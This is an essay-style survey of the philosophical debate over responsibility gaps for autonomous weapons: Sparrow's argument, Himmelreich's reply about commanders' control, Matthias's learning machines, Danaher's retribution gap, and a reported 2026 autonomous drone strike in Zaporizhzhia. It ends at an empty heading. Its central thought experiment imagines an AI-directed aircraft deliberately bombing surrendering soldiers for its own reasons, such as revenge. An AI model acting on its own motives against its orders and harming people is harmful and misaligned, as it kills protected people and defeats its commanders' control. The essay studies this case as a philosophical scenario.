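# The responsibility gap argument for autonomous weapons and the dispute over commanders' control

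## Autonomous weapons and the kind of responsibility in question

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces want such weapons partly because jamming does not stop a drone that can operate without a radio link, and because air combat may soon be too fast for human decisions. One of the objections philosophers discuss most concerns responsibility. Others can hold a soldier to account for killing people he should not have killed. But if an autonomous weapon kills them, the machine seems to be the wrong kind of thing to hold to account, and the officer who sent it did not pick the victims. According to the responsibility gap argument, no one is then morally responsible for the deaths, and this makes it wrong to use the weapon.

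Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, gave the responsibility gap argument its best-known form. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, replied that it fails at one premise, the claim that the commander (the officer who orders the weapon's deployment and sets its mission) has no control, or too little, over the harm. Both philosophers are concerned with only some computerized weapons and only some senses in which a person can be "responsible". Switching between those senses can easily make the argument seem to succeed or fail.

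### Which weapons

The definition above is close to the wording of Directive 3000.09, the US military's policy on autonomy in weapons. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses almost the same definition and points out a consequence that matters for responsibility: the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. Diplomats have converged on similar language. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The text is the provisional draft of a group of governmental experts that meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN framework for banning or restricting particular arms.

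Military writers often classify weapons by the human's role in the "loop" of finding, choosing and striking a target. With a human in the loop, a person selects each target and the weapon does not fire without that person. The American Reaper, a drone that a crew flies by satellite link, works this way. With a human on the loop, the system selects and fires by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, can run in this mode. With humans out of the loop, nobody can intervene after launch. The clearest reported example is a Russian drone that struck the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* notes that these are not agreed legal classes, and that the actual degree of control depends on the design, the deployment and whether an operator has a chance to intervene. A supervisor who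 has only half a second to veto a shot, for example, has little control over it.

Taken literally, the standard definition also includes landmines, which "decide" to explode when something presses on their sensors. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) puts landmines at one end of a spectrum and human beings at the other, with the interesting cases in between. He requires an autonomous weapon to be complex enough that, even when it functions perfectly, some uncertainty remains about what it will attack and why. This requirement is meant to exclude merely automatic systems, such as his example, Phalanx.

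### What armies have at the end of 2026

For years there were hardly any documented cases of out-of-the-loop weapons. In 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that the Kargu-2, a small Turkish-made attack drone, may have hunted down retreating soldiers with no data link to an operator. There is better evidence from Zaporizhzhia, where a drone flew into the city on 6 July 2026 with about five others, all without a radio link. Operators had launched them towards a petrol station, and according to a New York Times investigation summarised by Hindustan Times, the software then chose what to hit, most likely propane tanks of a kind it had been trained to recognise. The drone missed, struck the wall of an apartment building and killed three people. Investigators found no antennas for communicating with an operator. Two of the drones carried an unencrypted Nvidia minicomputer, so specialists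 could read the code that specified what the drone had been trained to attack. According to *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026), experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop.

People picked the petrol station, so one could say that the Zaporizhzhia drone's software picked only the aim point. In a UN session in September 2026, a speaker recorded the Geneva experts' understanding that a weapon still counts as autonomous if it chooses its own targets within a category that people have set. The case is different if the attackers have themselves determined a specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation. By that test, the drone counts as autonomous if it was searching for any propane tanks, but perhaps not if its operators meant the tanks at that station.

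Most drones used in Ukraine are less independent than this. With what soldiers call last-mile autonomy, an operator chooses the target and software steers the drone for the final seconds, staying locked on after jamming has cut the link. Both sides use it routinely. According to Hindustan Times, Ukraine's defence ministry said in September that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, and that a human still decides whether to use the technology. An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* thought it too early to talk of fully autonomous weapons and did not expect the operator to disappear even in the medium term. The US Air Force calls the first two uncrewed jets in its Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme semi-autonomous. There is no binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons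 regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that states agreed in November to spend two more years working on an instrument, without a mandate to negotiate a binding one.

### The surrendering soldiers

The philosophical dispute centers on an imaginary case that has two versions. In Sparrow's version, an aircraft directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly signaled that they want to surrender. Sparrow stipulates that there was no targeting error and no confusion in the orders. The machine knew the situation and the likely consequences, and it acted for reasons. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or wanted to frighten the soldiers looking on, or took revenge for the destruction of other robots. None of these reasons would justify the act, and a human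 being who did the same would immediately face a charge of war crimes.

In Himmelreich's version, a commander orders an autonomous drone to patrol a region and engage legitimate targets. The drone finds the column, wrongly classifies the surrendering soldiers as legitimate targets and bombs them. Himmelreich calls this an error of belief, since the drone was, so to speak, trying to follow its orders. He contrasts it with an error of intent, in which a machine sets out to kill people it has identified as illegitimate targets. Sparrow's case can be read as an error of intent.

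In both stories, the machine kills soldiers who have signalled surrender, which the laws of war forbid. Himmelreich's story is easier to believe because it requires only a misclassification, while Sparrow's requires a machine with something like motives. Sparrow's own 2016 paper explains why misclassifications are likely. A sensor that detects a rifle does not detect whether the man holding it is still fighting, which depends on context and takes fairly abstract reasoning to judge. The stories also differ in how we would judge a human in the machine's place. A pilot who knowingly bombs prisoners is a criminal, but one who makes an honest and reasonable mistake has a great deal to explain and may not deserve blame at all.

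### What "responsible" means

Saying that the drone was responsible for the deaths may simply mean that it caused them. In this causal sense, a landslide, the commander's order or the mechanic who fuelled the aircraft can also be responsible for a death. Sparrow sets this sense aside and asks about moral and legal responsibility, while Himmelreich considers only moral responsibility.

Someone can be legally liable without being morally responsible. A legislature could close the legal gap by making commanders liable for everything their drones do, but that would not settle whether a given commander deserved her punishment. Sparrow worries that such a rule would punish officers for things they could not control, so the moral question has to be answered before the legal one.

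Moral responsibility can also be forward-looking or backward-looking. Before the mission, the commander has forward-looking responsibilities, or duties, to find out how reliable the drone is, choose the region with care, and keep risks within bounds. The dispute concerns backward-looking responsibility, which Himmelreich describes as something a person acquires because of what she has done or brought about, and which permits others to react to her in certain ways. The two are connected, because neglecting a duty beforehand is a common ground for blame afterwards. But even if a commander fulfilled every duty she had, the bombed soldiers' families can still ask whether she is responsible for what happened.

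Himmelreich borrows the philosopher David Shoemaker's division of responsibility into attributability, accountability and answerability, and treats the three as aspects of one practice. Each concerns how others may respond to the commander if she is responsible. Suppose she had heard that units in the region were surrendering and sent the drone anyway. Attributability means that others may judge her as a person for what her order shows about her, perhaps callousness. Accountability means that the families may also resent and blame her for her lack of regard for the soldiers. Answerability means that she is open to a justified demand to explain and defend what she did, so they may ask why she chose that drone, region and day, and examine whether her reasons were good.

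Suppose instead that she had no sign of a surrender, that the drone had passed its tests and that the mission was worth the risk. She does not seem blameworthy then, if that means deserving blame for a fault such as malice, recklessness or negligence. Yet it would be odd for her to tell the families that their questions were not her concern. Himmelreich thinks that a person can be answerable without being blameworthy, and that answerability is serious because it brings an obligation to explain and perhaps even to apologise.

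Much of the dispute depends on which kind of responsibility is meant. For Sparrow, to hold someone morally responsible is to treat them as an appropriate object of blame or praise, and consequently of punishment or reward. Himmelreich says he is neutral about what responsibility is, but the responsibility he defends for commanders is primarily answerability. A commander could therefore be responsible in Himmelreich's sense even if there were nobody whom it would be appropriate to punish, as Sparrow's sense requires.

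### Control and foresight

The commander seems an obvious candidate for responsibility because she ordered the mission. Those who would excuse her rely on one of two conditions that philosophers traditionally place on moral responsibility. The control condition is that a person is responsible for something only if they had control over it. The epistemic condition is that a person is responsible for something only if they foresaw it or should have foreseen it.

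Either condition can fail while the other holds. If enemy hackers seize the drone in flight and turn it on the surrendering column while the commander watches her screen, she can see what is about to happen but cannot stop it, so she has foresight without control. If a saboteur has rewired her console so that the recall button releases the bombs, she controls whether they fall but has no way of knowing it. The epistemic condition also covers what a commander "should have foreseen", so one who never opened the report on the drone's error rate cannot plead that its errors surprised her.

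Each condition is necessary for responsibility, so a defender of the responsibility gap needs only one to fail. A critic who shows that the commander had control has not yet shown that she is responsible, because neither condition is sufficient. Himmelreich concedes this, calling control at most a partial ground of responsibility. Not every philosopher accepts the control condition, but Himmelreich grants it for the sake of argument.

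### Why not blame the machine?

Himmelreich classes autonomous weapons as merely minimal agents, which form beliefs, decide and act but cannot be morally responsible for what they do. He takes this as a basic assumption and reports that most of the literature shares it. A reader might dispute either that the weapons are agents or that they cannot be morally responsible.

Himmelreich claims that a drone has beliefs and makes decisions, but he means "decide" in the thin sense in which a driverless car decides to stop at a red light. He mentions two ways to defend this claim. On a functionalist view, a belief is any internal state that plays the role of a belief by taking in information and guiding action, and a computer can have such states. On another view, a system has beliefs and intentions if describing it in those terms is an efficient way to deal with it. The claim matters because it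 distinguishes the weapon from a flood, which can also kill people but raises no complaint of a responsibility gap.

Sparrow argues from punishment that the drone cannot be responsible. If responsibility makes someone a fit object of punishment, then a responsible machine must be one that people could punish. People could restrain or destroy a machine, but Sparrow thinks that, on the most plausible theories, punishment must make the offender suffer in a way that moves us. Learning that the machine had friction in its gears would not satisfy a victim's relative. We would also have to feel that we had seriously wronged the machine if it turned out to be innocent. A computer could make battlefield decisions far better than any human and still not meet these conditions. A machine that did meet them would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of human soldiers would still put moral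 persons at risk of death.

The argument depends on the link between responsibility and punishment, and someone who understands responsibility mainly as answerability will want a different reason. Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers comes closer to supplying one. Child soldiers make real decisions, and their commanders do not fully control them, yet we do not hold the children responsible, because they cannot grasp the full moral dimensions of what they do. Sparrow concludes that there is a category between tools and moral agents. Tools can contribute to a death only as causes, so any responsibility falls on whoever put them in place, while moral agents are persons who answer for themselves. He expects autonomous weapons to become more than tools but not, for the foreseeable future, to become moral agents.

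Some writers deny that autonomous weapons will ever fall into a responsibility gap. They hold that an autonomous weapon is still a tool, that its "decisions" are human decisions carried out later, and that its user is responsible just as an artillery officer is. They may well be right about the drone over Zaporizhzhia. Sparrow himself held in 2007 that fire-and-forget weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those raised by other long-range weapons. A drone that recognises propane tanks, using a computer that retails from $249, is closer to a fire-and-forget weapon than to a machine that takes revenge.

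## The argument, premise by premise

Matthias (2004) introduced the term in *The responsibility gap*, writing about machines that keep learning while people use them. Most of his examples were civilian. In one, the lifts in an office tower adapt to the building's traffic and leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a meeting at considerable cost. The system had by then changed its own settings, and the manufacturer could neither predict nor prevent the wait. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible. The paper attracted little attention at first. The Irish Times (2023) quotes John Danaher, a lecturer at the University of Galway, calling it "an obscure article in an obscure journal". Sparrow applied the worry to weapons in 2007. Roff (2011), in *Command Responsibility and Lethal Autonomous Robots*, applied it to the legal doctrine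 under which commanders can be liable for their subordinates' crimes. She imagined a war in 2034 in which several robots rewrite their own objectives and fire on civilians. She argued that the doctrine requires knowledge and control, and that the robots' commander would have neither. Himmelreich also cites a 2013 chapter by Roff, but notes that it too is about legal responsibility and treats the commander as one candidate among several.

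Matthias and Sparrow drew opposite practical conclusions from the responsibility gap. Matthias thought that modern societies cannot do without learning machines, for example in traffic control and medical diagnosis, and will have to adapt their morals and laws to the gap. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use autonomous weapons. Someone can accept that nobody is responsible for what a machine did and still think it right to use the machine, so Sparrow's prohibition needs premises beyond the gap itself.

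### What a responsibility gap is

Himmelreich knew of no definition in the literature that gave necessary and sufficient conditions, so he proposed one. On his definition, a responsibility gap exists exactly when all three of these conditions hold:

1. Minimal Agency: what happened is the act of a merely minimal agent.
2. Responsibility Void: no one is responsible for that act.
3. Lack of Moral Agency: a human who had done the same thing would be responsible for it.

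The Minimal Agency condition excludes harms that no agent brings about. Suppose a flood drowns the surrendering soldiers. No one is responsible for their deaths, but a human who had drowned them would be, so the case meets the other two conditions. There is still no responsibility gap, because a flood is not an agent. The condition also excludes whatever ordinary adults do, because they are more than minimal agents.

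Responsibility Void excludes cases in which someone is responsible for what the machine did. If the commander had heard about the surrender and sent the drone anyway, she may well be responsible for the bombing, in which case there is no gap, however independently the drone behaved.

Lack of Moral Agency excludes deaths for which a human in the machine's place would not have been responsible either. How many it excludes depends on the kind of responsibility. Suppose the soldiers' white flag was behind a ridge, where no pilot could have seen it. A human pilot who bombed them would not be blameworthy, so the drone's bombing leaves no gap in blame. He would still be answerable, though, so the drone's bombing might leave a gap in answerability. The definition also leaves open whether the imagined human has only the drone's information. In Himmelreich's own example, the drone misclassifies the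 soldiers. A human who saw only the drone's sensor readings might reasonably make the same mistake, but one who could see the men's raised arms would probably have to be careless to make it.

Animals are a harder test for Himmelreich's definition. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, list deaths by lightning and by hungry crocodile together as deaths for which normally no one is responsible. Himmelreich's definition separates them, because lightning is not an agent, while a crocodile plausibly has beliefs, decides to attack a swimmer and attacks. No one is responsible for the swimmer's death, but a human who had killed the swimmer would be, so the crocodile leaves a responsibility gap. Yet hardly anyone would see a moral problem of the kind that worries Sparrow. Himmelreich admits in a footnote that his definition "seems to over-generate" in the case of animals,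 and that this raises the question of why gaps are morally problematic, if they are. He assumes for the sake of argument that they are problematic at least for autonomous weapons.

One could try to repair the definition with a fourth condition, that somebody made or sent the minimal agent. This would exclude the wild crocodile and fit the complaint that armies choose to kill with autonomous weapons. But if somebody puts a crocodile in a public swimming pool, we normally hold that person responsible for what follows, so there is no longer a void. A death by drone is more troubling than a death by crocodile because somebody sent the drone, which is also a reason to suspect that somebody is responsible.

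Others define the gap differently. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, allows for degrees: there is a gap whenever leading theories let us attribute less responsibility than robust intuitions say someone should bear. On this definition there would be a gap even if the commander were slightly responsible for fifty deaths, whereas on Himmelreich's there would be none. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, builds the cause into the definition, so that no one is responsible because no one satisfies the control condition and the epistemic condition. A critic who finds one person with both control and foresight has then shown that there is no gap in this sense. On Himmelreich's definition, the critic would still have to show that this person is responsible, since control and foresight may not be sufficient. (Kiener himself thinks that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a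 gap.)

### The argument in numbered steps

With its usually unstated premises included, the argument about the surrendering soldiers runs as follows:

1. If anyone is morally responsible for the soldiers' deaths, it is the drone, the programmers or the commander.
2. The drone is not responsible, because it cannot be morally responsible for anything.
3. A person is responsible for the deaths only if that person had enough control over whether the drone caused them.
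4. The programmers did not have enough control.
5. The commander did not have enough control.
6. Therefore, no one is responsible for the deaths.
7. Someone ought to be responsible for the deaths.
8. If no one is responsible for these deaths although someone ought to be, then the same typically holds when autonomous weapons kill people they should not have killed.
9. It is wrong to use a weapon if this typically holds for the people it wrongly kills.
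10. Therefore, it is wrong to use autonomous weapons.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject at least one premise. Premise 2 rules out the drone. Premises 3 and 4 together rule out the programmers, and premises 3 and 5 rule out the commander. By premise 1 nobody else is left, which gives step 6. Premise 8 generalises from steps 6 and 7 to other cases, and premise 9 turns the generalisation into a prohibition. Himmelreich rejects premise 5, the control premise.

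Step 6 rests on elimination, so it fails if the list in premise 1 omits somebody. The list is quite short, and Himmelreich says that he restricts the candidates and cites other writers who would hold politicians responsible. Simpson and Müller think that when a military uses child soldiers, responsibility extends from the top of the chain of command downwards, and in a well-governed state up to the politicians as well. A defender can reply that a longer list does not help, because if the commander who sent the drone that morning had too little control over the bombing, the minister who approved its purchase five years earlier presumably had even less.

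This reply works for individuals considered separately, but less well for groups. Suppose one engineer decided how confident the drone must be before it fires, another approved the tests, and the commander chose a region in which units were likely to surrender. Each may have had too little control over the bombing, even though together they had a lot. Premises 4 and 5 do not rule this out. The defender has to add the group to the list and show that it too lacked control, or insist that responsibility must fall on an individual.

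Premise 7, that someone ought to be responsible, needs a separate defence. It is also easy to overlook, because the comparison with a human pilot can seem to establish it. A human who killed the swimmer would be responsible, but it does not follow that someone ought to be responsible when a crocodile does it. Sparrow defends the premise by treating it as a condition of fighting a just war.

The word "typically" appears in premises 8 and 9 because Sparrow accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which no one could justly be held responsible. He objects only to weapons whose nature makes this typical. The imagined killing of the surrendering soldiers is a single case, so it cannot show that autonomous weapons make this typical. If most wrongful deaths from autonomous weapons resulted from sloppy testing or from commanders who sent drones into crowded towns, premise 8 would be false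 even if no one could justly be held responsible for killing the soldiers.

### Ruling out the drone

Premise 2 has wide support, although Himmelreich cites Hellström and Burri, who would consider holding the weapon itself responsible. Sparrow defends the premise with his argument from punishment, but he takes the opposing view seriously and imagines how an army might punish a robot that earned wages and had projects of its own. The army could dock its pay, lock it up, shock it through the electrodes it uses to sense damage, or destroy it. He thinks this might satisfy our desire for revenge, but would not be punishment unless the robot really suffered.

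The requirement of suffering may be too strong. People hold companies responsible, yet a company feels no pain beyond that of its members. In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) use a different test, which requires a moral agent to be able to recognise moral reasons and act on them. They report that philosophers often regard organisations as moral agents in this sense, and typically regard autonomous machines as merely minimal ones. A drone that sorts images into fighters and non-fighters fails this test because it does not understand why surrender matters. Both tests therefore support premise 2 for the weapons that armies have now. If engineers later built a machine that responded well to moral reasons but felt nothing, it could pass the second test, but Sparrow would still have to say that it was not responsible.

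Robillard (2017), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, objects to combining premise 2 with the idea that the machine makes genuine decisions. He thinks it is incoherent to say that a weapon really decides whom to kill but bears no responsibility for deciding. It must be either a genuine agent or a social institution that people have built in physical form, and he favours the second view. In *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, he adds that it makes no moral difference whether a decision procedure runs as software or is carried out by workers in an office building. When a large bureaucracy produces a bad result that nobody in it intended, we do not conclude that the building decided. *What's So Bad About Killer Robots? (2018)* defends the related view that the weapons carry out targeting decisions their human programmers have made.

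If the drone is not a genuine agent, Robillard thinks there are two possibilities. The people who built and sent it may be responsible, to the extent that they knew or should have known what harm they were contributing to and could have done otherwise. Or no rational person could have foreseen the deaths, in which case they were an accident, no more problematic than any other unforeseeable malfunction of military equipment. In the numbered argument, the first possibility makes premise 4 or 5 false, and the second makes premise 7 false. Robillard concedes that he could be wrong and the drone could be a genuine agent. Its decisions would then be its own, and it would be responsible in proportion to its autonomy. It might also have rights, so switching it off could wrong it.

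Small children and animals seem to fall between the two options in Robillard's either/or. A four-year-old who pushes another child down the stairs makes that decision alone but is not morally responsible for it. Such an agent is coherent, so Robillard has not shown that a drone could not be one. But his conclusion may not need the either/or. If the four-year-old had fired a loaded pistol, we would ask who left it within reach, and we could do so without denying that the child decided to fire it. Likewise, even if a drone can make decisions without being morally responsible for them, that does not by itself excuse the people behind it.

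### Ruling out the programmers

Sparrow thinks it would be fair to hold the people who designed and programmed the drone responsible only if they had been negligent. They are natural suspects, since the drone presumably was not supposed to bomb surrendering soldiers, but he gives two reasons why they need not have been negligent.

One reason the drone's makers may not be responsible is that they may have told the army about its limits. If the manufacturer warned in its documents that the drone may attack the wrong targets, those who send it into battle anyway take over the responsibility. Matthias describes the same transfer for ordinary products. The user learns from an operating manual, even an implicit one, what a device will do, and so gains control over it. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer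 is responsible. Simpson and Müller give the example of a bridge with a public weight limit of 5 tons. If a 7-ton truck brings it down, the driver is responsible, but if it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible.

A warning plausibly relieves the manufacturer of responsibility, but only by moving that responsibility to the user. A manufacturer who warns the army that its drone sometimes mistakes surrendering soldiers for fighters enables the commander to foresee that mistake. So a warning creates a responsibility gap only if something else excuses the commander.

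The other reason is learning. Matthias explains how programmers lose control. In a conventional program, a person has written every instruction, so any error is that person's, and someone can find and fix it. In an expert system, which draws conclusions from stored rules, the programmer no longer determines the order in which things happen but can still read and correct the rules. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large table of numerical weights that nobody can interpret directly, so its makers can only infer what it has learned by testing it. With reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error in the environment in which it works, even testing is not enough, because the system keeps changing afterwards. Errors are part of how it learns, and its maker has to permit them. Matthias says the programmer has turned from a "coder" into a "creator of software organisms".

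Sparrow compares holding programmers responsible for what an autonomous machine does to holding parents responsible for what their children do after leaving their care. But parents of grown children are free of responsibility at least partly because the children have become responsible for themselves, and under premise 2 the drone is not responsible for itself. Younger children would be a closer parallel. Simpson and Müller discuss the murder of James Bulger, a British toddler whom two ten-year-old boys abducted and killed in 1993. If the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen it, Simpson and Müller think that no one was fully morally responsible for his death. They therefore accept that there can be gaps of the kind Sparrow describes.

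Simpson and Müller deny, however, that killer robots create responsibility gaps. Parents whose children have left home did not arm them, but Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, did arm children, and Simpson and Müller think he is plainly responsible for the killings that followed. They regard it as negligent to give children tools that take more technical and moral competence than children have, even for a permissible task. A learner driver's near-competence does not excuse the adult who hands over the car keys and stays at home. Similarly, programmers who build a weapon that will learn for itself whom to shoot are not much like those parents, because they have given a lethal tool to something whose competence they had a duty to check. This does not show that every programmer is responsible, since some will have checked carefully, but it does show that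 the machine's independence is not enough to excuse them.

Swoboda (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, challenges premise 4. He argues that the programmer is responsible because they control when and how the weapon learns from experience and can predict its "non-local" behaviour, presumably meaning its general pattern of behaviour rather than any single decision. The point about control is strong for weapons that stop learning before they reach the battlefield. Programmers can freeze a neural network after training and test the version that the army will use. They still won't understand every weight in it, but Matthias's worry about a system that changes after testing no longer applies. That worry still applies to weapons that learn in combat, although someone also decided to let them do so.

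Matthias anticipated something like the second point in a footnote. He writes that knowing that 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their optimal performance does not guarantee that a lift will make no errors, and so does not usefully answer the question of who is responsible. He seems to be right if the question is who controlled this particular bombing, because the programmer cannot tell from an error rate which column of soldiers the drone will misclassify. But a programmer who knows the rate and releases the drone anyway has helped to decide how often it will kill the wrong people. It is not obvious that she must also know which people it will kill to be responsible for something. So premise 4 is much more plausible about the particular deaths than about the risk.

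### Is the idea of a gap coherent?

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think that the dispute over who had control starts from a confused idea. They define a responsibility gap as a situation in which an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, even though no human being can be blamed for it. They then argue that there can be no such situation. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it. There can be a reason to do something only if it is possible to do it, a principle known as "reason implies can". So if blame is fitting, it must be possible to attribute it, which contradicts the claim that no one can be blamed. (Strictly, the contradiction also requires that the machine cannot be blamed, but premise 2 already says so.)

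The incoherence argument does not refute Himmelreich's definition, which requires that a human who had done the same thing would be responsible, but not that blame is fitting. The crocodile attack meets all three of his conditions, so they are consistent. The argument does threaten premise 7 if "someone ought to be responsible" means that there is now a reason to blame somebody for the deaths. Sparrow can instead take the premise to mean that, before the war, an army ought to choose ways of fighting for which someone will be responsible. The army can do this by leaving the drone in its hangar, so this reading is compatible with the principle that reason implies can. It gives the army a reason against using the weapon, without requiring anyone to blame people who cannot be blamed.

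Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also argue that many philosophers see gaps because some overlook that a harm may be nobody's fault, and others that people can be indirectly to blame. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car at the moment of the crash, but he could have prevented it by not getting in. People can also be indirectly to blame for harm they didn't do themselves. Someone who sabotages another person's car, for example, may be to blame for the accident that follows. Similarly, when a self-driving car kills someone, negligent engineers may be at fault. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) had already argued that the harms machines do are either blameless or indirectly the fault of designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers or regulators.

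This is a good reason to look further back than the moment of the bombing before accepting premise 4 or 5. It is less decisive when that search finds no fault. Suppose the engineers tested the drone properly and the commander had no sign of a surrender. On this diagnosis, the deaths were an accident and there is no responsibility gap. But Veluwenkamp and Hindriks define gaps in terms of blame, and the families might want someone to explain the deaths even if they accept that nobody was at fault, so a gap in answerability could remain.

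Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call the third part of Himmelreich's definition the anthropomorphic mistake. They ask why it should matter what we would say about a human. If machines are minimal agents, they argue, young children are a more apt comparison, and since young children are not blameworthy, that comparison suggests that nothing is wrong if no one is to blame. They are right that the human comparison cannot prove that someone ought to be responsible, as the crocodile example showed. But the comparison is not arbitrary in the case of weapons. If the army had not sent the drone, it might have sent a human pilot, who could have been held to account, but it would not have sent a young child. The comparison with a human therefore identifies what the army gives up when it replaces the pilot, though it does not settle whether giving that up is wrong.

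Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, proposes splitting the concept of a responsibility gap in two. An epistemic responsibility gap is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame. A control misalignment is a fault in how control is distributed. A death could involve either one without the other. Investigators might know that one of several firms trained a drone's target recognition badly but be unable to find out which. Or everyone might know who ordered a mission, while the only person able to recall the drone was a technician with no authority to do so. Both are real problems that armies can address by keeping better records or changing the chain of command. Sparrow described a different situation, claiming that no one is responsible for the soldiers' deaths even when everybody knows exactly who did what. Someone who adopts Veluwenkamp's two concepts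 can still object to autonomous weapons, but will need a different argument from the one in the numbered steps.

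## Why a wrongful death with no one responsible would matter

Even if nobody is responsible for the deaths of the surrendering soldiers, this counts against the drone only if Sparrow is right that someone ought to be responsible for deaths in war. Himmelreich grants this principle for the sake of argument and disputes only the claim that commanders lack control. If the principle is false, the responsibility gap argument fails whether or not commanders have control.

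### Sparrow's four grounds

According to Sparrow, an army fights justly only if others can hold someone responsible for the deaths of the enemies it kills, and especially for the deaths of civilians. He places this condition in *jus in bello*, the part of just war theory that concerns how to fight rather than whether to. He defends it on four grounds:

- **Respect.** The least an army owes its enemies is that someone accepts responsibility for the decision to kill them, or is at least a person whom others can hold responsible. Otherwise it treats them like vermin.
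- **The relatives.** Grieving relatives are entitled to know why the person died, including who was responsible and what that person's reasons were.
- **The rules of war.** Combatants must distinguish legitimate from illegitimate targets. This rule presupposes that we can say who is responsible for an attack that breaks it.
- **Deterrence.** If nobody can identify the people responsible for war crimes, nobody can prosecute them, and Sparrow expects this to have disastrous effects on how armies fight.

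Sparrow supports his appeal to respect by citing Thomas Nagel's essay "War and Massacre" (1972). Nagel held that whatever we intentionally do to a person must be aimed at him as a subject, so that he could recognise himself as the object of our attitude. Simpson and Müller point out that Nagel used this idea mainly to work out whom soldiers may attack, and that Sparrow extends it to the technology they attack with.

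The four grounds call for different kinds of responsibility. Deterrence requires someone a court can punish. The relatives need someone who can explain the death, and that person may have done nothing wrong. Sparrow's condition also covers the lawful killing of armed enemy soldiers. Nobody deserves blame for those deaths, so in these cases the condition can hardly require a culprit. It seems to require that someone takes responsibility for the decision and can give the reasons for it. This matters because most objections to Sparrow's principle are about blame.

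The appeal to the rules of war is the weakest of the four, because the rule about targets can apply without someone being responsible for every death, as long as there are people who can follow it. A speed limit applies to drivers even though some fatal crashes involve no speeding. Similarly, the rule about targets can guide a commander deciding whether a drone is accurate enough to send, even if the drone then kills a farmer without anyone having broken the rule.

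Sparrow thinks that landmines and weapons of mass destruction also violate his condition, because nobody decides which people they kill. Yet he admits in a footnote that we readily hold whoever used such a weapon responsible for all the deaths, since that person should have expected civilians to die. If so, someone is responsible for these deaths, and his objection must be that no one chose the victims. Showing that the commander is responsible would not answer that objection. But nobody chooses the victims of a stray artillery shell either, and Sparrow is content to hold the officer who ordered the shelling responsible for their deaths.

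Sparrow tolerates isolated accidents, calling them "regrettable, if inevitable", and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. The distinction rests on what the army knew beforehand, since a family's loss is just as great when the death was a rare accident. Any weapon can cause a freak accident, but an army that chooses one that typically leaves nobody responsible has decided in advance that the families will have no one to hold to account.

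### The wish to punish someone

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher describes another way such deaths could matter. When people suffer harm, they look for a culpable wrongdoer who deserves punishment. As robots become more independent, they will cause more harm, but the robots won't be fit to blame, and often their makers won't be either. Danaher calls this mismatch a retribution gap. He thinks only people who intended the harm, or were reckless or grossly negligent, deserve this kind of blame, so a somewhat careless engineer would not deserve it.

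Danaher uses psychological evidence to argue that people want retribution. People tend to see an agent behind events that have none. In experiments, they punish those who break a group's norms even when they lose something by doing so. Studies by Carlsmith and Darley also suggest that people base punishment more on what the offender deserves than on how it will affect future behaviour. Danaher says a gap in compensation is easier to fill than the retribution gap, because an insurance fund can pay a victim even if no one is at fault, but the fund can't be punished for the harm.

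Danaher sets military cases aside and does not object to robots. His argument does not establish Sparrow's principle, since people can want a culprit when there is none. Someone who believes in retribution should even deny that there is an injustice, because nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, reports that Danaher accepts this point but still warns that people may look for scapegoats and that the law may lose authority if it ignores widely shared intuitions. If a drone bombed surrendering soldiers, the most obvious scapegoat would be the officer who sent it. So Danaher's evidence supports Sparrow's fear that armies will punish officers unfairly more strongly than it supports the claim that armies owe the dead someone to hold responsible.

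People can also want to punish machines. After a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, apparently in retaliation. Kraaijeveld argues that such impulses are not evidence that anyone deserves to suffer. He draws on the philosopher Isaac Wiegman, who thinks that anger evolved because punishing people had useful consequences. If so, anger would make punishment seem right in itself whether or not it is, and the feeling would not be evidence either way. Kraaijeveld concludes that people should learn to control these intuitions, much as they should control their implicit biases. This may well be good advice for people who want to retaliate, but it doesn't affect the relatives' claim to an explanation, because someone can want to know why her brother died without wanting anybody to suffer for it.

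Some philosophers, following P. F. Strawson's "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), think that whether a person is responsible depends on our practices of holding each other responsible. On this view, the families' anger might itself help make someone responsible. Others think responsibility depends first on the person's capacities, such as control. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, place Sparrow, Danaher, Kraaijeveld and Himmelreich in the second group. If these four are right, anger can't make a commander responsible if the commander lacked the relevant capacities. Oimann and Tollon found nobody who combined the Strawsonian view with a belief in responsibility gaps.

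### Failures that nobody had to prevent

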